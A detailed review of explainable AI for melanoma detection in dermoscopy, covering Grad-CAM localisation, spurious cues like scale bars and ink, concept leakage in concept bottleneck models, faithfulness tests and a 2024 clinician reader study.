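A map can score well here just by finding the lesion. If the brown lesion covers 20 cells of the 7 by 7 grid and the clinician's outlines cover six of them, a map that fills the whole lesion scores 2 × 6 / (6 + 20) = 0.46. That may be why the plain network reached 0.39 although it was not trained on where the criteria were. A map can also match the clinician's outline when the classifier is responding to a different criterion, for instance if the clinician outlines streaks and the classifier marks the same margin for black dots.

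The classifier's advantage over the plain network partly reflects its training, because the loss rewarded maps that matched dermatologists' outlines. The result does show that the classifier learned to place its maps in areas similar to those dermatologists outline, even on lesions it had not seen before. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier bases its output on the signs the dermatologists saw there.

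Chanda and colleagues also divided the mean Grad-CAM value inside each lesion by the mean value outside it. They report a ratio of 35.9 for the explainable classifier and 4.1 for the plain network. If a lesion fills a quarter of the image, a ratio of 4.1 means about 58% of the total heat is inside the lesion, and a ratio of 35.9 means about 92% is. The training target affects this ratio too, since outlines of dermoscopic criteria lie on the lesion.

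The direction of the difference is not in doubt, but the exact values need some caution because the ratio becomes enormous when there is almost no heat outside the lesion. It exceeded 300 in 19 of the explainable classifier's 196 images and in four of the plain network's. Those four alone would raise the plain network's mean above 6, so the published 4.1 must be a median or another summary less affected by extreme values.

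### Rulers, ink and other false cues

Chanda and colleagues conclude from these two results that false cues barely affected their classifier. They argue that artefacts that alter a network's output almost always lie around the lesion rather than within it, and they write that the plain network "learned false associations significantly more often". However, they measured heat outside the lesion, which can suggest false associations but does not show how many the network learned.

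Such cues mattered in the surgical ink experiment mentioned in the opening section, from *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The researchers photographed 107 nevi and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, and the certified network classified both sets. They used heat maps to link the extra false alarms on the marked photographs to the ink, and when they cropped it out, specificity rose from 45.8% to 97.2%. That is higher than the 84.1% for the unmarked photographs, so something else about the surroundings or the framing probably affected the network as well. The researchers suggest that ink had been more common on melanomas in the training images.

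Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested scale bars on a set of the same size. They digitally added bars from six manufacturers to the photographs, so the versions differed only in the bar. Specificity without a bar was 87.9%. Four of the six bars reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%, and at 0% the network called every nevus a melanoma. Only two bars significantly reduced the AUC, which measures how well a network ranks melanomas above nevi. So with at least two of the four harmful bars, the network seems to have kept much of its ability to rank the lesions, but the bar raised the scores of too many benign ones above the threshold.

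Artefacts are common in the public collections that developers train on. For *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled seven kinds in 20,211 images. They found hair in 56.8% of the 19,000 images from ISIC 2019, gel bubbles in 37.2%, dark corners in 32.7% and ruler markings in 20.3%. The mix varies greatly between collections. Dark corners appear in 92.0% of PH2 but only 1.7% of derm7pt, so a network that had learned to use them in PH2 would find few in derm7pt. The labels record any visible trace of an artefact but not its location.

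Hair often crosses the lesion, and gel bubbles can sit on top of it. Several artefacts also resemble dermoscopic criteria. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues warn annotators that they may confuse ink with a blue-whitish veil, and hair with linear pigment structures inside the lesion. If a network makes the same mistakes, a hair across the margin could raise its score for streaks, and the map would highlight the area where a dermatologist expects it to.

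Hiding the lesion tests more directly what information the surroundings contain. In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Defresne, Coutier and colleagues trained and tested a network on images in which a box covered 70% of the pixels, including the entire lesion. It still reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.92 for their ordinary network. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset, though some of the information could be legitimate, such as sun damage to the surrounding skin. The experiment shows that the surroundings contain usable cues, but not how much the ordinary network relied on them when the lesion was visible.

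*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) found signs of such reliance on HAM10000, the collection from which Chanda and colleagues took their images. The method breaks a classifier's internal activity into components and uses a medical vision-language model to name them. Most of the named concepts fell on the lesion's border and the skin around it. For melanoma, they included "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches", neither of which is a dermoscopic criterion for melanoma. However, a classifier can legitimately use the border, since streaks occur there, and the vision-language model may have misnamed some concepts even where their location is correct.

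A heat map that highlights part of a lesion does not show which criterion the network used. The lower left of the brown lesion contains streaks and an off-centre dark area, and a network could respond to either, or to a feature that is not a named criterion, such as the average colour. For this reason, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, recommend using heat maps only as grounds for doubt. A doctor can treat heat on an irrelevant region as a reason to ignore the prediction, but heat on the lesion does not justify accepting it.

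### How far to trust Grad-CAM

These location measurements all assume that the map shows which parts of the image the network used. Young and colleagues trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from nevi in HAM10000 and tested this assumption on a few of them. Grad-CAM passed their basic checks. It gave the same map when they repeated the calculation, and its maps changed when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Maps that fail the second check often just trace edges, which is especially misleading in dermoscopy because a highlighted lesion border looks like a clinical finding.

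The maps were less useful for explaining individual diagnoses. All 30 networks misclassified one nevus as a melanoma, and the Grad-CAM map for it covered almost the whole lesion. Networks with the same AUC of 85% produced visibly different maps. For one lesion, one of these networks correctly predicted melanoma with a score of 0.999, while another predicted nevus with a score of 0.996, and its map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. The difference between these two maps is probably informative, since the networks made opposite predictions.

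One criticism of Grad-CAM is that averaging the gradients can hide where a pattern lowers the melanoma score. Suppose a learned pattern has an activation of 2 in each of two cells, and the gradients there are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2, although a stronger response in the second cell would lower the score. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies cell by cell and gets 6 and −2. This problem does not arise in a standard ResNet50, because the network averages each grid just before its final layer, which makes the gradient the same in every cell. But each cell still draws on pixels well outside the block it covers, so a ruler beside the lesion can influence a cell that the map shows as part of the lesion.

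Recent papers still treat a heat map that highlights the lesion as proof that a network works properly. *Two-Stage Fine-Tuning of ResNet50 for High-Sensitivity Melanoma Detection on Dermoscopic Images* (2026) states that Grad-CAM maps "confirm the model correctly attends" to the lesion, and illustrates this with six cases. It considers concentrated heat appropriate for malignant lesions and diffuse heat appropriate for benign ones. Under this interpretation, it is hard to think of a map that would be evidence against the network.

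*PEFT-MedSAM* (2026) reports 510 hits in 519 images on the pointing game, which scores a hit when the hottest point of the map lies inside the lesion. However, the network was trained to outline lesions, which it could hardly do without responding to them, so the result is little evidence about networks trained to diagnose. *Med-CAM* (2026) reports much less favourable results on HAM10000, where Grad-CAM maps broke into separate blobs and spread over background skin, fine hair and lighting artefacts. But the paper promotes a rival method, and the maps may also have been accurate, with the network really responding to the background.

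### The masking test

To test whether the regions Grad-CAM marked as important mattered to the network, Chanda and colleagues replaced the pixels in those regions with random ones and measured how much the output changed. If the streaks score for the brown lesion fell from 0.85 to 0.30 after they scrambled the lower left, the change would be 0.55. They repeated the test with importance cut-offs from 5 to 95, compared the results with those of the plain network, and concluded that their system remained faithful.

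A large change shows that the output depended on something in the scrambled area. If the map is a good guide to which areas matter, scrambling the area it highlights should also change the output more than scrambling an equal area elsewhere. A comparison with another network does not test that. In the brown lesion, scrambling would destroy the streaks, the dark area and the end of the ruler together, so the drop of 0.55 could be due to any of them.

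The other weakness is that no skin looks like a patch of random pixels, so the network may react to the strange patch instead of to the loss of the streaks. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters, using a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They removed patches of the scan in steps of 5%, starting with those the map ranked highest, and averaged the network's confidence over the whole process. Removing patches in the order given by a good map should produce a lower average than removing them in random order.

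| How they removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM order |
|---|---|---|
| Filled with black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Filled with white | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Filled with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Excluded from the network's computation | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM seemed hardly better than chance. Its score was much the same in every row, but the random order's score changed because black patches anywhere in the scan disrupted the network so badly that their position no longer mattered. When Poolpol and colleagues excluded patches from the computation, which leaves no strange patch behind, Grad-CAM was clearly better than chance and tied for the best of the six methods compared. HiResCAM did worse, at 0.417, despite its more careful arithmetic. These results come from one network of moderate accuracy on a different kind of image, so they support Grad-CAM only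 in a general way.

Transformers process an image as separate patches and can skip some of them. ResNet50 cannot, so anyone who repeats the test on the 2024 classifier must fill in the removed areas. A realistic fill is less disruptive than random pixels, but it could still affect the result, because a smooth pale patch in the middle of a lesion could look like a regression structure.

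## Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the stated criteria

The masking test cannot show which sign in a scrambled area the classifier used. A more specific test changes one criterion, either in the classifier's scores or in the image, and checks whether the diagnosis changes. For some classifiers, the design already partly shows whether the diagnosis depends on the stated criteria.

### What the 2024 and 2025 displays guarantee

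The 2024 system derives its diagnosis from the criterion scores by a fixed rule, so anyone with all the scores could reproduce it. But Chanda and colleagues showed clinicians in the reader study only the criteria with a calibrated score above 0.7, or the single highest-scoring criterion if none did.

Suppose the network gives the brown lesion from the earlier sections 0.62 for streaks on part of the margin, 0.58 for an off-centre dark area, and less than 0.3 for everything else. With a detection cut-off of 0.5, the system counts two melanoma criteria and classifies the lesion as a melanoma. Neither score passes 0.7, so the display shows only the streaks, which scored higher. With streaks alone, the rule would have classified the lesion as a nevus. The diagnosis therefore depended just as much on the dark area, but a dermatologist who would have dismissed that area as unremarkable can't tell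 from the display that the system counted it.

How often the explanations were incomplete depends on the detection cut-off, which the main text does not give. If the cut-off was 0.7, the display included every melanoma criterion that counted, but if it was lower, some explanations left criteria out. In 496 of the 1,714 readings with explanations (29%), no criterion passed 0.7 and the clinician saw only one. If the system diagnosed melanoma in any of those readings, the explanation must have left out at least one criterion that the rule needed.

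The published display rule also does not depend on which diagnosis a criterion supports. A lesion that scores 0.85 for streaks and has no second melanoma criterion is classified as a nevus under the two-criteria rule, so the screen would show "nevus" alongside strong evidence of streaks.

Chanda and colleagues describe the 2024 display differently in their 2025 paper, writing that it showed every predicted explanation, including those with low confidence. That would have hidden fewer criteria, but the 2024 paper states the 0.7 threshold several times and is probably more reliable.

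In the 2025 study, dermatologists saw only the most confident explanation, and the system computed its diagnosis through a separate output. Chanda and colleagues argue that the most confident explanation is more likely to be correct. If so, an explanation that cites streaks is a reason to expect streaks in the lesion, but not to think that the diagnosis depended on them.

The 2024 system computes its diagnosis from the scores, so that last step is faithful by design, even if the display omits part of it. It is unknown whether the scores themselves depend on the named signs, because the only faithfulness test in the main text masked image regions. The main text of the 2025 study reports no faithfulness test.

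### Concept leakage

A criterion score can also mislead by carrying information about the diagnosis beyond what the criterion means, a problem called concept leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain it with a model that tells cats from dogs using two concepts, fur and tail. Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts cannot separate them. But a network that has recognised the animal can score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the second part of the model can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores.

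If a network scored every melanoma 0.81 for dots and 0.79 for pigment network, and every nevus 0.79 for dots and 0.81 for pigment network, a dermatologist would conclude that all the lesions had both signs. A linear layer with large enough weights could still use these scores to separate melanomas from nevi perfectly.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If the dermatologist confirms the dots by setting their score to 1, she erases the small difference in score that encoded the diagnosis, and the model's output may become less accurate.

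### Leakage in x-rays and handwritten digits

The one-concept models mentioned earlier, from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, show how large leakage can be. They graded arthritis from knee x-rays. The table compares their root mean square error (lower is better) with that of models trained on all ten clinical concepts. The middle column shows the average over the ten one-concept models, and the bottom row shows the error of predictors that received the true concept values.

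| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one concept was almost as useful as ten. The researchers suggest that independent training may be the only safe option.

Even independent training did not ensure that a score depended on the right part of the image. In bird photographs, saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird with both joint and independent training, and maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. The researchers acknowledge that the saliency methods may have caused these results.

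Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too, although the concept predictor learns nothing about the final task. They trained a network on handwritten digits, excluding fours and fives, to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those scores. Both concepts are false for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

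This is because a score depends on both which side of the boundary between "four" and "not four" an image is on and how far it is from that boundary. A nine probably looks more like a four than a zero does, so it would score higher, although neither is a four. Similarly, streaks scores of 0.02 and 0.15 both mean "no streaks", but the difference between them still reflects what the lesion looks like.

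A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues resembles the two-criteria rule. The correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent signs were present, but the model had labelled scores for only two of the signs. Those two signs determine the answer when they match but not when they differ, so knowing only them gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing third sign, with an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers added an unlabelled score to capture the missing sign, but it did not do so consistently.

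Leakage is therefore likely to be worse when the concepts omit information needed for the diagnosis. This is a particular concern in melanoma, because dermoscopic criteria do not fully predict the pathologist's diagnosis.

### Labels that already contain the diagnosis

The 2024 system avoids the kinds of leakage in these experiments. Its training loss does not include the diagnosis, so training does not reward the network for encoding the diagnosis in the scores. Its fixed rule also uses only whether the network detected each criterion, so it cannot use small differences between scores.

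The diagnosis could still influence the criterion scores through the labels, because the annotators knew the diagnosis. Suppose they recorded streaks in 60% of melanomas and an off-centre dark area in 55%, but recorded each in only 5% of nevi. A network might be unable to detect either criterion but able to recognise melanomas from something else, such as the surrounding skin. It would then minimise its cross-entropy by giving every melanoma 0.60 for streaks and 0.55 for the dark area, and every nevus 0.05 for both. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule would find both criteria in every melanoma, including melanomas with neither.

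The attention loss makes such a crude strategy unlikely, because the network's map for streaks has to match the dermatologists' outlines. However, the loss controls only where the network responds, so the network could still be responding to some other property of melanomas in the same place.

The clearest case is "melanoma simulator", a label that one annotator chose for most of the nevus images. A network that learns to predict it is therefore learning something very close to "nevus". The label's score cannot change the 2024 diagnosis, but when the display gives "melanoma simulator" as the reason, it mostly restates the diagnosis.

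The 2025 redesign may have increased the risk. The network now predicts the criteria from internal features that are also trained on the diagnosis, so the criteria output can easily draw on information about the diagnosis. If the criterion labels follow the diagnosis, using that information will improve the criterion predictions.

All of this is an inference from how the team collected the labels and trained the networks. The main texts of the two studies report no test for leakage, so they don't show how much either system has. A direct test would use lesions in which the sign and the diagnosis disagree, such as nevi with visible streaks and melanomas without any, labelled by dermatologists who do not know the diagnoses. If those nevi got lower streaks scores than those melanomas, the score would be following the diagnosis.

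### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the diagnosis, c is the set of yes-or-no criteria and ĉ is the set of scores. H is the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis in bits. Suppose half of the lesions in which a system detects streaks are melanomas, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The researcher then divides these lesions into two equal groups by their exact streaks score. If 90% of the high-scoring group and 10% of the low-scoring group are melanomas, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

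This definition probably counts too much as leakage. A very high score may mean that the streaks are unmistakable, and such streaks may be better evidence of melanoma than doubtful ones. A dermatologist would not object to a classifier that used this difference, but the formula counts it as leakage.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares a model's scores with the experts' labels instead. The researchers rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the final answer, then train two simple classifiers on the first few, one with the labels and one with the model's scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the labels do, the difference is leakage. It is easiest to see among the least correlated concepts, whose labels should predict almost nothing. The paper also notes that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly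 affect performance, and that even accurately predicted concepts can leak.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does. Leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.108 for the worst of four designs. The ECBM design had almost no leakage (0.002), but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The 2025 melanoma system also predicts the diagnosis from the image and not from its criteria, so it could do very well on a leakage measure even if its criteria had no influence on the diagnosis.

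Both comparisons use the experts' labels as ground truth. If knowing the diagnosis influenced those labels, scores that reproduce them exactly will still show no leakage. Measuring leakage in the 2024 system would therefore first require new labels from annotators who did not know the diagnoses.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to pass only yes-or-no criteria to the final step, as the 2024 rule does. Havasi and colleagues say that these "hard" models avoid leakage but are often less accurate, for two reasons. The list of concepts may be incomplete, and the model usually predicts each concept separately, so it cannot learn that some combinations are impossible.

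They address the first problem with a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no variables that the model learns without labels. For the second, they let the model use its earlier concept predictions when it makes the next one. They report that hard models with these changes predict about as well as models that leak. In a melanoma classifier, the side channel might encode the colour of the surrounding skin, which would otherwise distort the streaks score. Anyone explaining the diagnosis honestly would then have to say that part of it came from unnamed variables.

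Their completeness score estimates how much the named concepts leave out:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score divides the information that the criteria provide about the diagnosis by the information that the criteria and the image provide together. A score of 1 means that the criteria capture everything in the image that is relevant to the diagnosis, and a low score means that they miss something important. The score would probably be too high on the 2024 labels, because annotators who know the diagnosis can let it influence how they label the criteria.

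Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that yes-or-no concepts are always enough. In their digit experiments, even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. They recommend that experts help refine the list of concepts when concept scores predict the answer much better than yes-or-no concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a "minimal" bottleneck, trained to predict each concept from an internal representation and the representation from the concept. An ordinary bottleneck is trained only on the first task, so its representation may contain other information. When the model is trained on both, the representation for streaks should be nearly the same in every lesion with streaks, leaving little room for extra information about the diagnosis. But this method also relies on the labels, so if annotators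 record streaks mainly in melanomas, the model will learn their version of the concept.

### Changing and comparing the scores

The simplest test, setting one criterion score to zero, reveals little about the 2024 and 2025 systems, because their designs already determine the result. The test also covers only the step from criterion scores to diagnosis, so a model can pass it even if its streaks score responds to rulers in the image.

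Replacing all the scores at once is more informative. A researcher could ask several dermatologists who do not know the diagnoses which criteria they see in each test image, then apply the two-criteria rule to their majority answers. If balanced accuracy fell well below the 2024 classifier's 81%, the classifier's scores may have contained diagnostic information that the visible criteria lack. Disagreement among the dermatologists could also lower the accuracy, so the researcher would need to compare it with the accuracy obtained using criteria chosen by dermatologists who know the diagnoses.

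Another test is to train two simple models to predict the diagnosis, one from the scores and the other from a list of which criteria pass the cut-off. If the model using the scores predicts much better, that suggests leakage, although some of its advantage may be legitimate because the scores also distinguish clear signs from doubtful ones.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) makes this comparison on bird photographs and also checks whether the displayed concept scores account for the model's predictions. The researchers train a linear classifier on these scores and compare its accuracy with the full model's. If the linear classifier is clearly less accurate, the full model may be using information that isn't in the scores. They caution that for a jointly trained bottleneck, some of the gap may come from differences in training instead.

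The 2025 melanoma system produces both criterion scores and a diagnosis, so it would be suitable for testing how often the scores alone reproduce the diagnosis. If they reproduced 95% of the diagnoses, they would at least be a good summary of the system's output. If they reproduced only 75%, the criteria could not explain the other quarter. Even a good match would not prove that the diagnosis depends on the criteria, because the system could detect melanoma separately for each output. It also would not validate the displayed explanation, which includes only one criterion.

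### Editing the image

To test the whole system, a researcher has to change the criterion in the image. The altered image is called a counterfactual because it shows how the lesion would have looked if one thing had been different. For the brown lesion, she would replace the streaks with a smooth margin, leave the dark area and the ruler unchanged, and compare the scores before and after.

| Streaks score | Melanoma score | Likely meaning |
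|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The diagnosis depends at least partly on the streaks |
| Falls | Unchanged | The network detects streaks, but they do not affect this diagnosis |
| Unchanged | Falls | The diagnosis responds to the edited area, but the "streaks" score measures something else |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The network does not respond to the streaks, or the edit was too weak |

In the 2025 system, the researcher would look for the failure described in the second row. The 2024 system has no separate melanoma score, so the researcher would instead check whether the number of detected melanoma criteria drops below two.

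Some image edits are simple, such as adding a scale bar, as Winkler and colleagues did. Repeating their experiment with a criteria-based classifier would show whether a scale bar raises the streaks score. If it did, the explanation would be wrong even though the diagnosis followed from it.

Removing streaks convincingly is harder and requires a generative model. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) used one, a diffusion model, on images of the retina. The algorithm combines this model with the gradients of a disease classifier and makes small changes to an image until the classifier changes its decision. For example, it adds signs of disease to a healthy retina but preserves the blood vessels and the optic disc. Specialists judged the results realistic.

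This procedure starts from the diagnosis rather than a named criterion, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to test. DeGrave and colleagues used generated counterfactuals in the audit mentioned in the opening section. Two of the features they found, skin texture around the lesion and colour balance, are not dermoscopic criteria, so an explanation limited to those criteria could not have reported them. Chanda and colleagues report no comparable audit of the 2024 or 2025 system.

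An edited image can look realistic and still be a poor test if the edit changes more than one feature. Rahman and colleagues found that lesions with high and low scores for blue-whitish veil differed even more in their blood vessels. A generator trained on similar lesions might alter the vessels whenever it adds a veil, and the researcher would then attribute the vessels' effect to the veil. She could ask dermatologists who do not know the purpose of the edit to list every difference between the original and edited images. She could also make an equally large edit that leaves all the criteria unchanged. If this edit changes the diagnosis just as much, the classifier is probably reacting to traces of the editing.

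### Are checkable criteria useful anyway?

Chanda and colleagues concede that guiding a network towards human criteria may make it miss patterns that people do not notice. They argue that in melanoma detection, the benefit of explanations that doctors know and can verify outweighs this loss. On this view, an explanation that lists "streaks" is useful even if it is not entirely faithful, because a dermatologist can look for them herself.

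A clinician can check whether a lesion shows the sign that a system gives as its reason. How useful this check is depends on how often she will find the sign when the diagnosis is right and when it is wrong. In the worst case, the system prints "blue-whitish veil" under every diagnosis of melanoma without checking for one. At the rates in the 2016 study by Carrera and colleagues, she would confirm the veil in 35 of 100 correct melanoma diagnoses and in 19 of 100 false alarms. She would confirm it more often in the correct diagnoses only because a veil is itself weak evidence of melanoma, and she could have looked for one without the system. In the 19 false alarms, seeing a veil would give her a reason to accept the wrong diagnosis. In the other 65 melanomas, not seeing one might lead her to doubt the diagnosis even though it is correct.

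A system that detects veils reliably would do much better. It would report veils mostly where they are visible and could draw her attention to one she had overlooked. This benefit requires accurate criteria but not faithful ones, so the defence holds here, and would hold even for the 2025 design, in which the criteria have no direct effect on the diagnosis.

Confirming the stated criteria does not justify greater trust in the diagnosis. A dermatologist who sees streaks may treat the classifier's report of melanoma as separate evidence. If the explanation is faithful and complete, the classifier relied on the same streaks, so its diagnosis adds little to what she has already seen. If the explanation is unfaithful, the diagnosis came from something else, which could be a subtle sign of melanoma or the end of a ruler in the image, and she cannot tell which by confirming the streaks.

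She also can't check some explanations, such as "melanoma simulator", by looking at the lesion. To check a diagnosis of nevus from the 2024 system, she would need to know which melanoma criteria came close to the cut-off, but the display usually shows a nevus criterion instead.

Better wording could prevent some of these misunderstandings. The 2024 system could truthfully report "melanoma, because the network detected streaks and an off-centre dark area" if it listed every melanoma criterion that counted toward the diagnosis. The 2025 system's design supports only a weaker statement, such as "melanoma; the network also detected streaks".

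## Measuring accuracy, confidence and trust in the 2024 reader study

An explanation's faithfulness to the classifier does not determine whether it helps dermatologists, so researchers have to measure its effect on their diagnoses directly. Few had done so when Chanda and colleagues ran their reader study in 2022. The team knew of only one earlier large study of AI explanations in dermoscopy, and its participants had mostly ignored the explanations.

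### Three phases with the same lesions

Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images three times between July and December 2022. In the first phase, they worked without AI support. They chose between "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" and "melanoma", selected criteria from the fixed list, outlined them on the image and rated their confidence. The "excise" option reflects ordinary practice, since dermatologists often remove nevi that they can't confidently call benign. When calculating accuracy, the researchers counted both nevus answers as "nevus".

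In the second phase, the classifier's diagnosis appeared beside each image, and the clinicians also rated their trust in it. In the third phase, they saw the same diagnosis with an explanation. Because the diagnoses were the same in both phases, their accuracy cannot explain any difference in the clinicians' results. The clinicians knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in both phases.

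At least two weeks passed between phases. The images came in the same order each time, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians that they had seen the lesions before.

Each set of images was small because annotation took so long. In a pilot study in May 2022, Chanda and colleagues had asked 12 dermatologists to annotate 40 images in half an hour, which was far too many because the participants first had to learn the list of criteria and the software. In the main study, each set contained seven melanomas, seven nevi and a repeat of the third image in 13th place to measure how consistently each person answered. The 14 sets covered 196 lesions. The researchers assigned clinicians to the sets at random, but everyone received the three kinds of support in the same order.

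The study had 113 people finish the first phase, 117 the second and 116 the third. Seven people from the pilot joined for the second phase. Comparisons with the first phase include 109 people, and comparisons between the second and third include all 116. These numbers work out to about eight clinicians per set, although the paper gives the group size as four to six.

Of the 116 participants who finished, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were residents and one was a nurse consultant. According to the journal's *Reporting summary*, they worked in at least 33 countries, 41 had more than ten years' experience as dermatologists, and recruitment favoured people at university clinics with an interest in research.

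### The display in the third phase

The display named and outlined each criterion and stated whether the classifier had found "strong evidence" of it (a score above 0.7) or only "some evidence". For the brown lesion from the earlier sections, the display might show strong evidence of radial lines on part of the margin, with an outline around the lower left.

Two board-certified dermatologists helped design this display. They objected to heat maps that hid the lesion, and they wanted a quick way to check whether the named sign was in the marked area. The developers also tried darkening everything outside the outline, but the dermatologists said this made the rest of the lesion harder to assess.

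An outline loses the gradations of a heat map, so a viewer cannot see which part of the marked area mattered most. In the *Peer Review File*, Chanda and colleagues say that this detail is especially useful for debugging a network. They consider the outlines unsuitable for clinical use in their present form, and suggest that a medical device should let doctors switch between the two displays and adjust the threshold. The study did not compare outlines with heat maps, so the case for outlines is based only on the preference of two advisers.

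The paper describes the outlines as enclosing the top 20% of Grad-CAM values in one passage and values of 0.7 or higher in another. If each map runs from 0 to 1, these rules can produce different outlines. On a 7 by 7 grid, the top 20% is always about ten cells, but if only three cells reach 0.7, the second rule encloses just those three. On the brown lesion, the first rule might enclose the streaks, the dark area and the end of the ruler, while the second might enclose only part of the margin.

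This 0.7 is a value on the map, separate from the criterion score of 0.7 that counts as strong evidence. When a reviewer asked about the cut-off for strong evidence, Chanda and colleagues called it "a reasonable rule of thumb". Their group had earlier found that rejecting predictions below 0.7 improved accuracy the most, but had used uncalibrated scores.

### Accuracy and excision

The table combines balanced accuracy from the paper with figures from its supplement, where Chanda and colleagues also report what the clinicians would have done with each lesion. A melanoma counts as removed if the clinician answered "melanoma" or "nevus (excise)".

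| Measure | No AI | Plain AI support | Explained support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Sensitivity | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Specificity | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas removed | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi left in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Plain AI support raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points (P < 0.0001). Of the 109 clinicians compared, 77 improved and 31 got worse. Adding explanations raised it by a further 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34); 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. In the companion post, a team member writes that Chanda and colleagues had expected explanations to improve accuracy and that the result came "much to our surprise".

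With seven melanomas and seven nevi, one more correct diagnosis raises a clinician's balanced accuracy by about 7 points. The average gain of 0.9 points therefore amounts to one extra correct diagnosis for every eight clinicians.

A P value of 0.34 means that if explanations had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time. It doesn't show that the effect is zero. If 0.34 is unadjusted, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +2.8 points. The researchers adjusted P values for multiple comparisons, and if 0.34 is an adjusted value, the interval would be narrower. The result is compatible with a slight loss of accuracy or a gain close to the 2.8 points the team reported in 2025.

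According to the *Reporting summary*, the researchers set a minimum of 30 participants based on the central limit theorem, and kept everyone because more observations give more robust results. They did not choose the sample size to detect a gain of any particular size.

The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 81% on the test set that supplied the images, about 8 points higher than the clinicians reached with its help. The clinicians would have done better on average by copying its answers, and the explanations did little to narrow the gap.

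With explanations, clinicians' sensitivity rose by 4.0 points and their specificity fell by 2.2 points, so balanced accuracy changed only slightly. They answered "melanoma" more often for both melanomas and nevi.

Most of the gain in sensitivity seems to have come from relabelling. With plain AI support, clinicians would have removed 90.3% of the melanomas, including 26.5% that they labelled "nevus (excise)". With explanations, they would have removed almost the same share, 90.5%, including 22.6% labelled "nevus (excise)". The explanations appear to have led some clinicians to call a lesion a melanoma when they would have removed it anyway. The label can still matter, for instance to how urgently the patient gets treatment.

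At the same time, clinicians left fewer nevi in place. Scoring the removal decision like the diagnosis, by averaging the last two rows of the table, gives 66.1% without AI, 69.6% with plain AI support and 68.2% with explanations. The supplement gives no intervals or tests for these figures, so the drop with explanations may be due to chance. But removal is the outcome in this study closest to what happens to a patient, and the figures give no sign that explanations improved it over plain AI support.

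The balance between sensitivity and specificity also depends on how common melanoma is. Half of the lesions in each set were melanomas, compared with about 22% of those in the training data. Among 100 lesions split evenly, the changes in the third phase would mean two more melanomas recognised and one more nevus mistaken for a melanoma. In a clinic that sees 500 lesions, 25 of them melanomas, the same changes would mean one more melanoma recognised and ten more nevi mistaken for melanomas. Balanced accuracy would rise by 0.9 points in both cases. This calculation assumes that clinicians would behave the same way in a clinic, which is doubtful, because people who see many melanomas in a row may become more inclined to diagnose them.

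### Dermoscopy experience

Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy tended to gain more accuracy from explanations. The rank correlation between reported experience and the change in accuracy from support without explanations to support with them was 0.2 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.37, P = 0.03). The association is weak, with experience accounting for about 4% of the variation in the ranks.

In the preprint, Chanda and colleagues report results for five groups of clinicians. At one end of the scale, the 15 who took part in regular scientific discussion of dermoscopy had the largest gain in accuracy. At the other end, those who rarely used dermoscopy lost accuracy, but there were only seven of them. If each of those seven had misjudged one more lesion, their average accuracy would have fallen by about 7 percentage points.

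With plain AI support, the group that rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy. The least experienced clinicians are unlikely to be the most accurate, so their score was probably partly luck. A group that scores unusually well by luck tends to do worse next time whatever the display shows, which is called regression to the mean. The group's later decline is therefore weak evidence that explanations confuse inexperienced clinicians.

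The paper concludes that the most experienced clinicians "benefited most" from explanations. The companion post is more cautious and closer to what the data support. It says that the expected gain in accuracy may exist among the most experienced users, but that the group was too small for sound statistical claims.

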